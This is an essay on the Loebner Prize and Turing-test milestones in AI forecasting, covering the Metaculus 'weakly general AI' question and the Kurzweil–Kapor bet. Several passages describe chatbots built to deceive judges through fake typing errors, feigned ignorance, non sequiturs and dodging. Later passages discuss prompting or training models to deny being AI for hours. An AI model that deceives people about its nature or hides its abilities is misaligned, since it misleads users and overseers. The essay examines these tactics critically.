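# The Loebner Prize as a warning about imitation-based AI milestones in forecasting

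## What the Loebner Prize measured and what its winners did

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest from 1991 to 2019 for computer programs that hold typed conversations. In most years, judges talked to the programs and to some hidden humans, and the author of the program they found most human-like won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. Hugh Loebner, the American manufacturer who founded the contest, also offered silver and gold medals for programs that judges could not tell from a human, but nobody ever won either. Forecasters later used the silver medal to help define the arrival of "weakly general AI". By then, critics had argued for decades that the yearly winners succeeded through tricks. Their complaint is relevant to any milestone based on imitation, because a program might reach it without the ability people had in mind.

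### Turing's game and his forecast

The contest goes back to a thought experiment by the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a parlour game. A questioner sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the questioner, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

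In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. In a three-party test, the form closest to Turing's game, the judge talks to one of each and says which is the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine.

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Quick, exact arithmetic would expose a machine at once, so a machine in this game gains by hiding one of the few things it does well. Turing assumed, without examining the theory of the game, that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give. The Loebner entrants did work out strategies for winning the game.

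Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this prediction from the test itself, which sets neither a conversation length nor a pass mark. Many people have since confused the two and treated fooling 30% of judges as a pass.

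### The contest and its medals

By the late 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists had discussed the Turing test for decades, but as far as Loebner knew, nobody had held one. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, he gave this as his main reason for starting the contest. The Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a Massachusetts research centre for behaviourist psychology, agreed to run it, and a committee under the philosopher Daniel Dennett spent almost two years on the rules. The first final was held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991.

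After a decade, the Loebner Prize offered $100,000 with the gold medal, $25,000 with the silver, and $2,000 with the yearly bronze, according to Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003). The organisers stated on the prize's home page that the bronze went to the year's best entry "irrespective of how good it is in an absolute sense".

The format kept changing. In 1991 ten judges ranked all the programs and confederates (humans who take part alongside the machines and try to be recognised as human) on a single scale. Judges at Dartmouth College did the same in 2000, ranking six programs and four humans after conversations of about fifteen minutes each, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). Shah (2009), who coordinated the 2008 contest, dates the paired format to 2004, with judges talking to a program and a human in parallel for more than twenty minutes. The 2008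 final cut this to five minutes, the length in Turing's forecast, after a preliminary phase of two-party tests described in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*. Later organisers went back to long conversations.

From 2014 the AISB, a British learned society for AI research, ran the contest at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing worked. The 2018 final there, with four judges and 25-minute rounds, was the last Turing test in the series. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports that the contest became part of a public exhibition with 17 chatbots the next year. There were no human confederates, and visitors knew they were talking to programs and voted for the ones they found most human-like. No contest followed, and by 2020 journalists were describing the prize as defunct.

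Accounts differ on what the silver medal required, which matters because forecasters later relied on it. de Aenlle (2001) wrote in *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* that a program had to fool half the judges in a text conversation to win silver, and also handle speech and vision to win gold. Another common version is that the program had to convince judges that the human was the computer. Loebner's own rules for 2006 (Loebner Prize, 2005) are the most exact. Four judges each compared every program with a different confederate for 27 minutes and divided 100 points between the two according to how human they seemed, with no ties allowed. A program won silver if at least two of the four judges gave it 51 points or more.

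Under that rule the two popular wordings mean the same thing, because two of four judges is half, and a judge who must choose between two witnesses cannot call the program the human without calling the human the program. A real conflict remains, because the BBC (2015) reported that fooling half the judges would win the $100,000 and end the contest. Its reporters probably combined the threshold for the silver prize with the reward for the gold. In an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Loebner (2001) confirmed that the winning program had to handle audio and visual input, a condition he had added after Dennett's committee resigned.

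### How entrants won

Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was a referee at the first Loebner Prize final. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), he writes that the prize committee knew no program of the day could handle an open conversation, so it added two rules. Each entrant chose a single topic, and judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". Most entrants picked modest topics, such as burgundy wines or second-grade school, but Joseph Weintraub picked "whimsical conversation".

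Weintraub's program worked much like ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. It matched a keyword to a stock remark, then repeated the judge's sentence with the pronouns swapped. When a judge mentioned the dull weather and asked for a joke, it replied with the old line about everybody talking about the weather, then asked why the judge needed to tell it about being ready for some fun. Five of the ten judges rated it human.

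Shieber thought the choice of topic explained most of this. Whimsy is a style of talk, so a nonsensical reply still counts as on topic, and the judge takes any reply that happens to fit as a sign of wit. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times. Both would have broken the rule against trickery.

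The score was inflated because equipment failures had left only two confederates, the minimum that the judges had been told to expect. Any judge who mistook a human for a machine therefore had to call a program human as well. Shieber estimated that this caused one or two of the errors. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a confederate who talked about Shakespeare, for a machine, at least one because they thought no human would know that much. Clay's display of knowledge counted against her, which gave programmers a reason to limit how much knowledge their programs displayed.

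The organisers lifted the topic restriction in 1995, and judges could now ask trick questions or type nonsense. The judges all worked in or around the computer industry. The programs did considerably worse, but Weintraub still won.

The Australian programmer Jason Hutchens studied that result before building his own entry, and *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996) is an unusually frank account of what he learned. He gave himself one month, February 1996, to show that something was wrong with the contest if a month's work could win it. He read the transcripts of every earlier final and listed what gave programs away. The worst fault was word-for-word repetition. Judges disliked "I don't know" but tolerated non sequiturs, and long replies seemed more human than short ones.

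Hutchens based his program, HeX, on the list. It first searched a database for an unused ready-made reply that matched a keyword. If it found none, it checked for the usual traps, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a prepared joke. If neither step worked, a second program called MegaHAL strung words together at random, based on how often words followed one another in its training text, and HeX used the result if it contained at least two of the judge's keywords. Otherwise, HeX inserted the judge's own phrase into one of several hundred templates, so it would answer a question about a "glooble" by saying it didn't know what a glooble was. Now and then it changed the subject to something for which Hutchens had already written answers. When everything else failed, it accused the judge of bad grammar. Judges in those years watched each reply appear as it was typed, so Hutchens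 also had to fake typing speed, pauses and spelling mistakes.

HeX won the 1996 contest.

Hutchens's paper compares two other entrants, Thomas Whalen and Weintraub. Whalen's program played a barely literate night cleaner in trouble over a stolen radio, and it gave real answers to questions about that story. Hutchens considered it more sophisticated than Weintraub's program. Whalen won in 1994, when each program still had its own topic, but lost to Weintraub in the open contest of 1995. He attributed the loss to his refusal to use non sequiturs. The judges agreed that his program had the clearest personality but gave it no credit for that.

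Richard Wallace's ALICE, which took the bronze in 2000, 2001 and 2004, chose from a very long list of canned answers and, according to Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), kept no memory from one exchange to the next. The best result in a paired final came in 2008, when the top program, Elbot, fooled 3 of 12 judges in five-minute conversations. Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?*, written by a confederate in the 2009 contest, compares that result with the 30% in Turing's forecast. It also says that chatbots made sense from line to line but lost coherence over longer stretches; one claimed at different points to be happily married and to be still looking for love. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won five times between 2013 and 2019, more than any other program.

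### Goodhart's law in the contest

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people aim at the measure itself. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to Turing's game and predicts that the first entity to pass will lack the quality the test is supposed to detect.

The Loebner Prize was meant to measure something like understanding. Loebner hoped the contest would advance AI and serve as a tool to measure the state of the art. Judges ranked the programs by how human each seemed after some minutes of typing. With a year or less to prepare, programmers would have found it very hard to produce replies that showed understanding, while replies that merely hid its absence took almost no effort, so they worked on hiding it. Hutchens's rule against repetition and the fake typing errors raised a program's rank without adding to what it could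 understand. After a few rounds, the ranking mostly reflected how well programs concealed their lack of understanding.

Goodhart's law does not fit the prize perfectly. It describes a measure that works until people make it a target, and this one probably never worked. ELIZA fooled people in the 1960s with no prize at stake, and Weintraub's program fooled half the panel at the first final, before entrants had any Loebner transcripts to study. Part of the problem was that the test was a bad measure. The law applies more clearly to later contests, when entrants studied the records of earlier ones and built programs to suit them.

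### The critics and Loebner's replies

Shieber criticized the contest by comparing it to an imagined yearly prize for the highest human-powered flight, founded in 1492. The first winner has springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, too soon for anyone to invent the airfoil, so his rivals build bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress. Shieber argued that a technology prize needs a clear purpose and a task just beyond current reach, and he cited the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959 and won in 1977, as one that had both. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, under the topic "men vs. women", which Shieber described in a postscript as a win for bigger springs.

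Loebner had two answers. He argued that a prize someone is certain to win every year gives entrants the security to pursue long-term goals, and that primitive winners encourage others to enter. But Hutchens won after a month's work, against some rivals who had been at work for years, so the prize gave entrants little reason to take on long-term research. Loebner also thought that work on springs might have unexpected uses, such as better coach suspension. That is hard to refute, and even Hutchens allowed that the contest might stimulate some advances in language interfaces to databases.

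In 1995 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke the prize. Loebner's joking reply did not address the objection. He said that the contest would end when somebody won the gold medal, that Minsky would then owe the winner $100, and that Minsky was therefore a co-sponsor. He listed Minsky as one for years.

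To repair the contest, Dennett proposed a qualifying round, modelled on the compulsory figures of ice skating, in which programs would have to resolve pronouns or supply the unstated premises of arguments. Loebner refused and Dennett resigned. Dennett told Salon that no serious laboratory would enter a contest that tested programs so lightly that a hobbyist's entry could beat a real language system. Organisers used a mild version of his idea in 2011, when they screened entries with questions such as who is youngest if Dave is older than Steve and Steve is older than Jane, according to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011). However, an audience still chose the finalists by voting for the most human-like answers.

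Loebner's best defence came in a letter to Salon, in which he asked how his contest differed from the exercise Turing described, now that the "horrible rule" restricting conversation had gone (Loebner, 2003). The conversations differed little, but Loebner's contest paid somebody every year whatever the result.

### Bronze and silver

The two medals need separate treatment because only the bronze depended on how the other programs performed. An unconvincing program could win the bronze if the others were worse, so any trick that put it slightly ahead could earn prize money. To win the silver, a program had to seem more human than actual humans to at least half the judges, and no trick achieved that.

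The bar for the silver medal was not especially high. If each of four judges had an independent one-in-four chance of being fooled, the rate Elbot managed in 2008, a program would fool at least two of them, and win silver under the 2006 rule, about 26% of the time. At a one-in-ten chance, it would win about 5% of the time. A program that could have sustained Elbot's rate through 25 minutes of questions would probably have won within a few years by luck alone. In the longer rounds for which detailed results survive, no program fooled a judge in 2011, according to the University of Exeter, or in 2015, according to the Bletchley Park Podcast's *Rory Cellan-Jones* (2015).

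The way the test was run, and not just the fixed threshold, kept later programs from winning the silver medal. Judges could choose any topic, hold long conversations and compare the program with a human, and they set out to expose the machine. In 1991, under rules that stopped judges from checking, Weintraub's program fooled half of them with a trick. A Turing test is adversarial when its judges try to expose the machine, but the silver medal did not guarantee such a test because the organisers rewrote the rules so often.

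The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that entrants designed their programs to win the yearly prize, with no thought of passing the full Turing test. If so, hardly anyone with real resources ever tried to win the silver medal by trickery, and the fact that it went unclaimed for so long is only weak evidence that trickery would have failed.

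## How Metaculus used the silver medal to define weakly general AI

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened on the forecasting site Metaculus on 18 January 2020, a few months after the last Loebner contest. In it, an author listed as Anthony asked when a "weakly general" AI would first appear. One of the four conditions was passing a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal. According to Metaculus, about 1,800 people had made forecasts by the second half of 2026.

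Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. When a question asks for a date, each forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible dates, and the site combines these into a community forecast. People usually quote its median, the date by which the community gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that a scoring system rewards accuracy over time, which gives forecasters a reason to update their forecasts. The scores depend on the resolution criterion, the written condition that settles a forecasting question or bet. Someone has to compare events with that condition and enter an answer. If the answer is unclear, the question resolves as Ambiguous and nobody receives a score.

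### The four tests

The question's text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), begins with the disagreement among experts. In one survey it cites, half of AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. Anthony hoped that Metaculus could narrow the range, and defined the target as one AI system able to do four things:

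- pass a Turing test "of the type that would win" the Loebner silver medal, and do so reliably;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
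- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The Atari game is hard for learning programs because a player must make a long sequence of correct moves before scoring any points, so trial and error gives little feedback.

A "unified system" clause ruled out simply combining four specialist programs. The system had to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress and name objects while playing the game. Scott Alexander, in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), thought this easier than full human-level intelligence, but expected that a system would need some impressive general ability to succeed in such different fields. Combining the tests also guards fairly well against the methods of the Loebner entrants. HeX, the 1996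 winner, could answer a sum with a prepared joke, but that would earn no marks on the SAT. The drawback is that the resolution date depends on whichever test is passed last, even if that test has little to do with what people mean by general AI.

The question can resolve when somebody demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could. If people disagree, Anthony picks two AI experts, and the three decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date when the developers first publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be well before the ruling. The question could therefore resolve without anyone holding a Turing test, if a trusted laboratory announced that its model would pass one and nobody objected.

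### What changed when the contest ended

The wording of the Loebner criterion in March 2026 matched the question's early text. Metaculus had no pressing need to change it, because a test "of the type that would win" does not require a medal or even a contest, and the last Loebner final with a Turing test had taken place more than a year before the question opened. The SAT condition was the one that changed, losing its limit on exams in the training data. One critic had thought it very unlikely that any leading model met that limit, and doubted that the laboratories would reveal what they had trained on.

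The end of the contest, though, made the criterion much harder to apply. Loebner's organisers had recruited the judges and confederates, set the length of the conversations and announced the result. Without them, forecasters had to decide what a winning test would have looked like, and they had several versions of the rules to choose from because the rules had changed so often. Judges in 1991 were not allowed to use trickery, while those in 2018 had 25 minutes a round to try whatever they liked.

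Metaculus staff clarified in a comment that they interpreted the silver criterion as an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges, rather than by judges with little or no knowledge of the field. They based this on old transcripts in which Loebner judges put Winograd schema questions to the chatbots. A reader could easily have concluded the opposite, because the criteria for Metaculus's companion question about "general AI", without the "weakly", explicitly call for an adversarial Turing test. The Decoder contrasted that test with a "classical" one, in which a person only has to believe that the machine is human.

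The staff comment did not specify the number of judges, the length of the conversations or the pass mark. It also did not change the written criterion, which leaves disputes to Anthony's panel. It is unclear how much weight the panel would have to give the comment.

The same gap came up on Manifold, a site where people bet on questions that other users write. In the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market based on the Metaculus question, a user asked what would happen if nobody tried the Loebner silver test. The market's creator had already said that the question would be decided by looking back on 1 January 2026 and judging whether the criteria seemed met.

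### What "reliably" would take

The program has to pass "reliably", a word the text does not define. In the 2018 format, a program faced four judges and needed to fool at least two of them. A perfect imitator, which no judge could tell from a human, would fool each judge half the time. It would have a 1 in 16 chance of fooling no judges and a 4 in 16 chance of fooling exactly one, so it would lose almost a third of its contests. The LessWrong user hold_my_fish noticed this problem in *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) but did not know how the organisers allowed for it.

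A much weaker program can win too. If judges decide independently, a program that fools one judge in four, as Elbot did, has only about a 26% chance of winning a single contest but about a 78% chance of winning at least one of five.

| Chance of fooling each judge | Wins a given contest | Wins at least one of five | Wins all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 50% (perfect imitator) | 69% | 99.7% | 15% |
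| 68% | 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

If one win is enough, a mediocre program will probably pass given a few attempts. The yearly contest at least limited the number of attempts. Now a developer could run a silver-style test privately as often as it liked and publish only a successful run. Requiring a program to pass "reliably" guards against this, and Anthony may well have chosen the word for that reason.

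Reading "reliably" strictly, as winning nine contests in ten, causes the opposite problem. A program would have to fool each judge about 68% of the time, so judges would have to find it more human than the actual humans. Its developers would then have reason to exaggerate whatever judges take as signs of humanity, as Hutchens did with his fake typing errors. A real person in the program's place would win only 69% of contests, so no ordinary human could do this reliably, even though the question describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated human.

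The problem is that the test has so few judges and sets the pass mark exactly at a perfect imitator's average score. With 100 judges and a pass mark of 40, a perfect imitator would pass about 98% of the time, and the 25% program less than once in a thousand attempts. According to the copy kept by Longterm Wiki, the companion question on general AI deals with the ambiguity more simply, by accepting a single demonstration. That removes the unfairness to a good imitator, but a poor one could pass by luck unless the test has enough judges.

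### Two questions about the silver test alone

Metaculus also had questions about the Turing test apart from the other three conditions. On *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. As of December 2024, the question was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution. In October 2025, the site listed another question on how many years after the silver Turing test was passed AGI (artificial general intelligence) would be developed, and 41 forecasters gave a median of 1.33 years.

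The other question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest, and attracted five forecasters. Their median was July 2031. They gave a 10.4% chance that a program would win within the first four weeks and a 0.5% chance that the medal would go unclaimed until after 2100. But no contest was running, so somebody would have had to revive it before any program could win. The question resolved as Ambiguous, with a resolution date of 14 March 2025.

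Five people are too few to represent Metaculus, and some of the odder numbers may come from careless entries. Even so, their forecast makes sense only as a guess about when AI would be good enough to win, which is a different question from the one posted. The weakly general AI question avoided the same result because it included the phrase "of the type that would win", but that wording meant somebody would eventually have to judge what would have won.

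### The forecast from 2020 to 2026

The community's median forecast for the weakly general AI question has moved a long way in both directions. In the table, the figures for 2020, 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder, the 2021 figure from Alexander's post, and the later ones from Metaculus itself.

| Time of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| February 2021 | 2036 |
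| About spring 2022 | October 2042 |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 |

The earliest forecasts deserve little weight because only about 20 people had answered, compared with 747 by spring 2023. The drop of more than sixteen years between 2022 and 2023 is harder to dismiss. The Decoder attributed it to advances in language models.

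ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, but it probably came out too late to explain the drop in the median forecast from 2042. In March 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, noted that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). The median that month was April 2028, so if Mollick is right, it had already fallen from 2042 to before April 2028 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

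January 2026 passed without a resolution. In June, Metaculus listed a median almost exactly two years away, with the middle half of the forecast running from November 2026 to March 2032. The median then moved more than nine months earlier, and in the latest figures the middle half runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and mid-2026, yet the expected date moved more than two years later. That would be surprising for a forecast of general ability, but it could happen if the forecast depends on particular demonstrations. Each month in which nobody plays *Montezuma's Revenge* under the stated conditions, or stages a convincing silver-style test, pushes the date back however good the models have become. The forecasters may also have read the criteria more closely as the date approached.

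### Which test was the hardest?

In May 2023, hold_my_fish argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four requirements because it was the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point in a program can spend the rest of a 25-minute round on it, whereas an SAT paper stays the same whoever takes it. In hold_my_fish's experience, even an unpracticed judge could usually tell a chatbot of the day from a human in two minutes, unless the human was pretending to be a bot.

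The 2018 preliminary round, by contrast, consisted of 20 set questions with no follow-ups. hold_my_fish thought that a suitably fine-tuned GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would probably be indistinguishable from a human on them. This round was easier to pass more because the judge couldn't follow up than because any one question was easier.

Programs also had to avoid appearing too capable. Steve Worswick, Mitsuku's author, said that if you ask someone for the population of Norway, an exact figure does not sound human, while "no idea" does, though it is neither intelligent nor useful. hold_my_fish expected that developers could fix this fairly easily with fine-tuning or careful prompting, but a model without either would fail.

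At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by July 2024. hold_my_fish found it hard to imagine how one could, and none did. The outcome only mildly supports the argument, since events with a 25% chance usually do not happen.

Other forecasts suggest that the community did not see the Turing test as the main obstacle. On the separate question, forecasters gave a 60% chance that a program would pass the silver test by 2026. In August 2025, according to Metaculus, forecasters gave a 25% chance that one system would meet all four conditions by 9 January 2026. Together, these figures imply that even if a program passed the silver test in time, the chance of a single system meeting all four conditions was only about 42%. This estimate is rough because the forecasts come from different groups and dates.

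Forecasters may also have had an easier Turing test in mind. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029, about nineteen months after the median for weakly general AI. Under the staff interpretation, the silver test is also informed and adversarial, so either the extra length accounts for the whole gap or many forecasters had never seen the staff comment.

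### Whether forecasters answered the written question

Several people discussing the forecast online suspected that users were forecasting AGI as they personally understood it. One called this a sign of "epistemic rot" on a site meant for careful forecasting, but another thought regular users were well used to noticing where a question's criteria differ from its intent. Neither had direct evidence, and the medal question, which had five forecasters, supports the sceptics only slightly.

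The confusion is easier to document among people who quoted the forecast. The Decoder reported that weakly general AI should be able to perform all the tasks a typical college graduate finds easy. The criteria list only four such tasks, which is a far lower bar.

The question as written could also resolve too early or too late to mark the arrival of general AI. One commenter observed that all the tasks are short, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to do a knowledge worker's job, which involves projects lasting days or weeks. The same commenter noted that a judge could identify a mainstream chatbot at once by asking how to make chemical weapons and getting a lecture about its principles. Its makers could perhaps remove that behaviour in an afternoon, but the question counts only systems that exist. A company with good reasons to make its model refuse such requests, and no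 reason to make it pass for human, could therefore have a very capable system that fails the silver criterion.

### Mollick's count

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick posted on 14 February 2026 that AI had met three of the four criteria. By this account, GPT-4.5 had passed the equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. In 2023, hold_my_fish had joked about a text-only system meeting every criterion except the video game.

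Mollick's list credits three different models, while the question requires a single system. Later models can generally do what earlier ones did, so this matters less than the difficulty of finding one that also learns the game. The Winograd entry is also looser than the criterion, because Anthony asked for a robust version of the challenge, such as the Winogrande data set, and Mollick named only the original.

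The Turing test is the most doubtful item. Mollick called the Loebner Prize a weak Turing test, and GPT-4.5 had passed a test with five-minute conversations. That might satisfy someone thinking of the 2008 Loebner contest, which Elbot nearly passed and which also used five-minute conversations. But it falls well short of the standard hold_my_fish had in mind, four informed judges with 25 minutes each, which is closer to the staff interpretation. The criterion doesn't specify the judges or the length of the conversations, so Mollick and hold_my_fish could each cite a real Loebner format to support their view.

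Mollick returned to the subject in March, remarking that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *The Threshold of Weak AGI*). A laboratory could train a model to explore a pyramid in a 1984 video game and announce that weakly general AI had arrived. Anthony's panel might then have to rule on the Turing test after all. The question was still open in the second half of 2026.

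## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and other attempts at a stricter test

The silver-medal criterion did not specify who the judges would be, how long they would talk or how many of them a program had to fool. Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had put most of these details in writing eighteen years earlier, in 2002, when they bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor predicted that none would, and Kurzweil that one would. It was the first bet run by the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

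### What each man argued

In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor argued mainly that a computer has no body, senses or feelings, and that people rarely write down what they know about having them. Kurzweil expected machines to learn largely by reading, but Kapor thought books would leave out too much. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect SAT score, which depends on recalling facts, but not one fooling "a smart judge bent on exposing it". He was also sceptical because of the field's record. In the 1980s, investors had put a lot of money into expert systems, programs that were supposed to match human specialists but worked only in narrow areas.

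Kurzweil argued from rates of progress. He estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion operations per second and expected ordinary chips to reach that before 2020. Software was the harder part, but scientists had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he thought they would understand how the whole brain works well within thirty years. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002), he called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument, but answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and could learn by dealing with people.

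Neither man foresaw how the strongest candidates would be built. Language models learn mostly from text, which Kapor thought could not work, and the brain scans Kurzweil was counting on contributed little to their design.

Kurzweil wrote that no "set of tricks or simpler algorithms" could get a machine without full human intelligence through a properly designed test. Kapor bet against him but also assumed that a good judge would see through tricks. Kurzweil thought the test was harder for a machine than for a person, because a person can talk about a real past while the machine has to invent one and keep it consistent. He concluded that a machine would need to surpass human intelligence to pass. If he is right, AI would reach human level some time before it could pass a strict Turing test.

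### The rules

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the full rules. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and together they choose the third member. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone whose position is between theirs.

The committee picks three judges and three confederates, whom the rules call "foils". The judges must not know the confederates, even by reputation. Judges and confederates must all be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether implanted or external. Read literally, this rule would bar judges from running replies through an AI detector and confederates from asking a chatbot what to say.

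Each judge then spends two hours exchanging text messages with each of the four candidates (the computer and the three confederates). All four may lie about their lives. The three judges' interviews make up one trial and total 24 hours. A session has at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews.

At the end of a trial, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must label it human.
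- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two confederates.

Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation can call for a session before 2029 and choose the computer. A committee member who calls for a session must find the money for it. The foundation does not have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of that year.

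The rules address several of the Loebner Prize's faults, although neither they nor the essays mention it. Two hours gives a judge far more time than any Loebner final did to catch a program repeating or contradicting itself. Judges can raise any subject, unlike the Loebner judges in 1991. Kapor or his deputy helps choose the judges and can insist on demanding ones, although no rule requires experts. A program can't win merely by outperforming weak competitors, and the limit on sessions makes it harder to succeed through repeated attempts.

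### How many trials must the computer pass?

In their rules, Kurzweil and Kapor set a minimum of three trials per session but did not state how many the computer has to pass.

The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that judges decide independently, that each names exactly one candidate as the machine and ranks it last, and that a judge who names someone else is equally likely to give the computer any of the other three ranks. A judge who cannot tell the four candidates apart will name the computer a quarter of the time.

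| How often each judge identifies the computer | At least two judges call it human | Passes a trial (both conditions) | Passes at least one of three trials | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (perfect imitator) | 84% | 56% | 92% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 66% | 3% |
| 75% | 16% | 9% | 24% | under 0.1% |

The ranking makes it harder for a weak program to pass by luck, but it also makes a perfect imitator fail a trial 44% of the time, so the bet has the same problem as the silver medal. If one trial is enough, a program that judges catch three times out of four has about a one-in-four chance of winning the bet in a single session. If the computer must pass all three trials, even a perfect imitator will probably lose.

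The committee writes the detailed procedures and could settle this in advance. But Kurzweil's and Kapor's representatives would want opposite answers, so the third member might have to decide.

### Eugene Goostman

The rules proved useful in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. It had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, just over the 30% in Turing's forecast. People around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he told them the congratulations were premature.

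Eugene Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old whose first language was not English. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) regarded this as a restriction in effect, although Kevin Warwick, the Reading professor who announced the result, had stressed that the conversations were unrestricted. A judge will forgive such a child for bad grammar and large gaps in knowledge, much as judges excused nonsense from Weintraub's program as whimsy. The conversations also reportedly lasted only five minutes, and Kurzweil thought a program had a good chance of fooling naive judges in that time.

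He also published his own chat with the program. When he asked it for two plus two, it accused him of being a robot. When he asked how many marbles were in a bowl, it replied "Not too many". After he told it where he lived, it complained twice, in the same words, that he hadn't. Hutchens had built HeX in 1996 to avoid such repetition.

When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the test had been rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

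Kurzweil had little choice but to turn down the win. The bet's committee had not organised the Reading test, and the test's five-minute conversations were far shorter than the two hours the bet required, so the result could not have counted whatever the score. If the two men had bet only on whether a computer would "pass the Turing test", they would have had to argue about what the phrase meant.

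In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that knowledgeable observers would debunk the early claims that a machine had passed the Turing test. He also predicted that machines would cross the real threshold long before most people agreed that one had passed.

### What stricter rules leave unsolved

Strict rules make a test take more work to run. Unless Kapor concedes, Kurzweil can win only if a committee meets, recruits the participants and completes at least 72 hours of interviews. The weakly general AI question, by contrast, can resolve on a developer's credible statement.

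It is also unclear who would enter a suitable program. Commercial models are trained to say that they are AI, and the bet requires one to deny it for hours. In the comments on *AGI When?*, a Manifold market on when an AI will pass a high-quality Turing test, one trader argued that nobody will ever train a model to lie as much as the bet requires, so Kurzweil should lose "by the letter". This goes too far, because GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test with only a persona prompt, an instruction to pretend to be a particular kind of person. It is much less certain that a prompt would work for two hours with a judge who keeps asking whether the program is an AI.

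A very capable model could also fail by seeming too clever, as Cynthia Clay, a human Shakespeare expert, did in 1991. The same trader recalled somebody suggesting that Kapor would break the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory on the grounds that the AI was not "dumb enough". The trader disagreed because Kapor's essay is explicitly about how hard it is to imitate a person, and the essay supports that reading. Kurzweil could still ask for a rule change, since he and Kapor can agree to change any rule that conflicts with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence.

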